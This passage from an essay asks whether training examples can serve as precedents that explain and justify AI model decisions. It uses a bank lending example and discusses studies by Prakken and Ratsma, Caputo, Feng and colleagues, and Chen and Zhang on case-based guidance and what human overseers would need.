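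Even if the cited case didn't influence the model, a defender of the precedent argument can reply that judges too may decide first and look for precedents afterward. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilization to compulsory vaccination. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as Caputo reports, thinks Holmes reasoned from a very general idea of the public welfare and used the analogy to justify an outcome he already preferred. But a critic can reject the analogy without knowing what Holmes was thinking, because vaccination, unlike sterilization, doesn't prevent people from having children. In the same way, Robert can object that James owed much more than he does, whether or not James's file affected the model.

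This reply is convincing about justification, but it doesn't help an overseer predict or repair the model. Lawyers can hold a judge to her published reason in the next case, but nothing holds a model to a reason if a separate program picks the citation after the model has produced its output. The model might refuse Robert, with his short credit history given as the reason, and then accept someone whose history is even shorter. The officer would notice only if she compared the two cases.

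### A large data set can support either side

In a large data set, a program can often find a training example to support either decision. Prakken and Ratsma measured this using records of 7,032 customers of a telecom company, some of whom had canceled their service. They counted a case as consistent if no case at least as strong for the same outcome had received the opposite one. In a random sample of 500 customers, 84 percent of the cases were consistent, compared with only 48 percent in the full data set.

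They then trained a model on the data and looked for a perfect precedent for each of its predictions. A perfect precedent has no relevant difference from the new case, so it forces the predicted outcome under Horty's result model. They did the same with 500 applications to a master's program.

| Data | Correct predictions with a perfect precedent (percent) | Wrong predictions with a perfect precedent (percent) |
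|---|---|---|
| Telecom, 500 customers | 75.6 | 59.3 |
| Telecom, 7,032 customers | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Admissions, 500 applicants | 95.1 | 68.8 |

With the full telecom data, an overseer learns almost nothing from finding a perfect precedent. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, finding one raises the probability that a prediction is right to only 80.6 percent. Not finding one lowers it to about 66 percent, but that would happen in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

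A stricter rule for choosing precedents would make the choice less arbitrary. Under Prakken and Ratsma's rule, an average of about 77 past customers tied as the best precedent for a case in the full telecom data. Van Woerkom and colleagues instead choose the precedents with the fewest relevant differences from the new case and, among those, the ones with the most features identical to it. This reduced the average to 2.1, though they call their definition somewhat ad hoc. It doesn't remove the conflict, because the same rule can also find best precedents for the other side.

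A better reply is to show the overseer the conflict. The telecom model had an F1 score of 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones, so she has reason to be more careful when a strong precedent supports the opposite decision. Prakken and Ratsma suggest telling users about such conflicts and showing them cases with the opposite outcome.

Some of the conflicts may be artificial, because the researchers decided which outcome each feature favored by its correlation with the outcomes. They point out that this can go wrong if, for instance, a purple color makes a mushroom more likely to be edible only when the mushroom is large.

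### Caputo's comparison of judges and models

Caputo compares how a judge extends past decisions to a new case with how an AI model extends patterns in its training data. Past decisions often fit several answers, so both need something else to guide the choice. He looks for that guidance in two theories of law and matches each with a way of training models.

Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should first reject interpretations that don't fit the most important earlier decisions, then choose from the rest the one that shows the law in its best light according to principles such as justice and fairness. Caputo compares this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer outputs that follow a list of principles written by developers. In his comparison, a model learns to fit past text in its initial training and learns the principles later. He notes that the match is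 imperfect because Dworkin's judge applies principles of justice even when she checks for fit, while a model in initial training learns whatever patterns the text contains.

Sunstein is skeptical of broad principles and thinks judges should reason from one concrete case to another. People who disagree about justice can often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. They may agree, for instance, that an internet service should treat children differently from adults without agreeing on why. Caputo compares this with efforts to guide models through collections of judged cases.

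A principle like "do what is good for humanity" leaves the model to interpret the words. Cases avoid that problem, but someone still has to decide which similarities count. Sunstein admits that analogical reasoning can't supply the criteria for this, since "everything is similar in infinite ways to everything else".

An officer who followed Dworkin in reviewing James's file would look for a principle that makes sense of the bank's past lending, perhaps that it should not lend people more than they can repay. James's large remaining debt would fall under that principle, and Robert's small one probably would not. If she followed Sunstein, she might settle for a narrow reason, such as that a recent inquiry combined with a large debt justifies a refusal. That reason wouldn't cover Robert either. Both theories require a reason that connects the two cases, and a similarity score doesn't provide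 one.

Caputo suggests combining the two approaches. People would choose a principle such as fairness, and a language model would write cases that test the limits of that principle. People would then judge whether each case was a proper application of the principle and could explain why. If people who had chosen different principles gave the same answer, their agreement could guide the model in later cases.

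Caputo's proposal is about guiding what models do. He compares training data to precedent in the sense that both shape later decisions, but he doesn't argue that showing someone a training case explains or justifies an output. He also suggests using models to check whether a judge's ruling is a plausible extension of past cases. Valvoda and Cotterell's results are a reason for caution about such checks, because their models predicted rulings without using precedents as judges do.

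### Building a collection of judged cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build the kind of collection Caputo has in mind, using legal advice as an example. Each case pairs a question that someone might ask an AI system with judgments about which responses would be appropriate.

The researchers began with 33 questions, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what legal strategy to follow. In six workshops, 20 legal experts, including two law students, discussed which details affected how an AI should respond. For the game company, these details included whether any users were minors, where the company operated, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

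GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question, each with one detail changed. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it independently, and in a third they share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public edit the cases and rate five styles of response, from a refusal to specific advice, for appropriateness and possible harm.

Changing one detail at a time addresses Hart's problem with the hat. If people accept specific advice in one version and reject it in another, the detail that changed is probably the reason. But the experts have already decided which details can change. Caputo objects that this excludes people who think other details matter, and he would let the public guide the process instead.

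Feng and colleagues warn that a case may make a weak precedent if it is ambiguous or people don't have firm views about it. The warning makes sense when a case only lacks details, which someone can add. But if people disagree even when they know all the details, excluding the case removes guidance where it is most needed. Legal precedents are useful partly because they settle such disagreements.

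The proposal includes no test of whether such a collection improves a model's behavior. Caputo wrote that when he drafted his essay in 2024, nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model. He has since begun working with the University of Washington team.

### Precedents for moderators

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether past decisions help people and a language model make new ones. In one task, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments posted in one of three communities. In the other, 60 online participants rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from written rules, such as the community's own guidelines, and others from past decisions.

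Those who used precedents saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one, and their decisions. They marked each case as a precedent or as "doesn't apply", which corresponds to distinguishing it. The program then adopted the most common decision among the chosen precedents, using the most similar case to break ties. GPT-4 Turbo also selected precedents this way, one past case at a time, and the program again determined the final decision.

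The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5 percent level.

| Group whose decisions they tried to match | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7* | +23.6* |
| Raters who had been targets | +19.1* | +20.8* |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3* | +23.9* |
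| r/Games | +16.0* | +32.9* |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 | +10.6 |

These large gains come from small samples. Each participant judged ten cases, and the human results cover 30 comments from r/AmItheAsshole, 20 from r/Games and ten from r/Coronavirus.

Much of the benefit may have come from holding participants to the precedents they selected, rather than from showing them similar cases. After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own decisions, which didn't have to follow the precedents. These free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules in the four groups where binding precedents had helped. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate.

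The experiment doesn't show how much people's selection of cases contributed. A program could have decided by a vote of all 15 retrieved cases, without asking anyone which ones applied. Chen and Zhang plot the accuracy of such a vote but don't report testing it against people's selections. In their simulations with fewer retrieved cases, accuracy leveled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in r/Games. With only one to three cases, accuracy was unpredictable, although the differences were not significant. Many displays in earlier experiments showed only two or three neighbors.

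"Accuracy" here means agreement with what the group had already decided. For comments, the correct answer was whatever the moderators had done, and for posts, it was the average rating from earlier raters with the same experience of toxic content. Precedents therefore made people's decisions more consistent with the group's past ones. If moderators had wrongly removed many comments written in a particular dialect, people who followed precedent would have scored higher by repeating the mistake.

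For some tasks, a decision may be correct largely because it is consistent with past decisions. Whether a comment belongs in a community depends largely on what the community accepts, which its written rules may not fully describe. In lending, by contrast, an officer can match every past refusal and still turn away people who would have repaid. Chen and Zhang tested precedents only against the group's own decisions.

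They checked archived copies of the communities' guidelines for changes in standards and found no significant ones over the period, but unwritten norms could still have shifted. They also divided the comments at random, so some of the "precedents" may have been more recent than the decisions people were trying to match.

### What an overseer would need

To use past cases as precedents, an officer would need to see the best ones on each side. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) similarly argues that legal explanations should explain why one outcome was reached over another instead of only presenting similar cases. It also warns that an automatically chosen contrast may be poor and confuse people. For Robert, the display could show the closest customers who defaulted and the closest who repaid, list the differences that count for or against him, and give the number of similar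 customers with each outcome.

She would also need reasons attached to the labels. An officer who decides a case could record the facts she relied on and the policy that applied. For an outcome such as a default, the bank could record the cause, if known. If the record shows that James defaulted because a fire destroyed his shop, the officer can see that his file has little bearing on Robert's.

Writing reasons for every training case would be impractical at a bank and impossible for a language model trained on billions of documents. A smaller set of reviewed cases is more realistic, but most of them might not be training examples, and citing those would not show what influenced the model. Reading the cases also takes time. Chen and Zhang's study took participants 30 to 45 minutes for ten cases.

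Finally, she would need the power to distinguish a precedent, and someone at the bank would need the power to overrule it. Chen and Zhang's "doesn't apply" button lets a person set a past case aside without explaining why. A bank could require a written reason, so that the next officer can check whether her own case differs in the same way. Overruling would mean marking a decision as one that officers should no longer follow, with a date and an explanation.

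Neither power changes the model by itself. If the bank overruled its old refusals that were based on recent inquiries, the display could stop showing them immediately, but the developers would still have to repair the training data and retrain the model.
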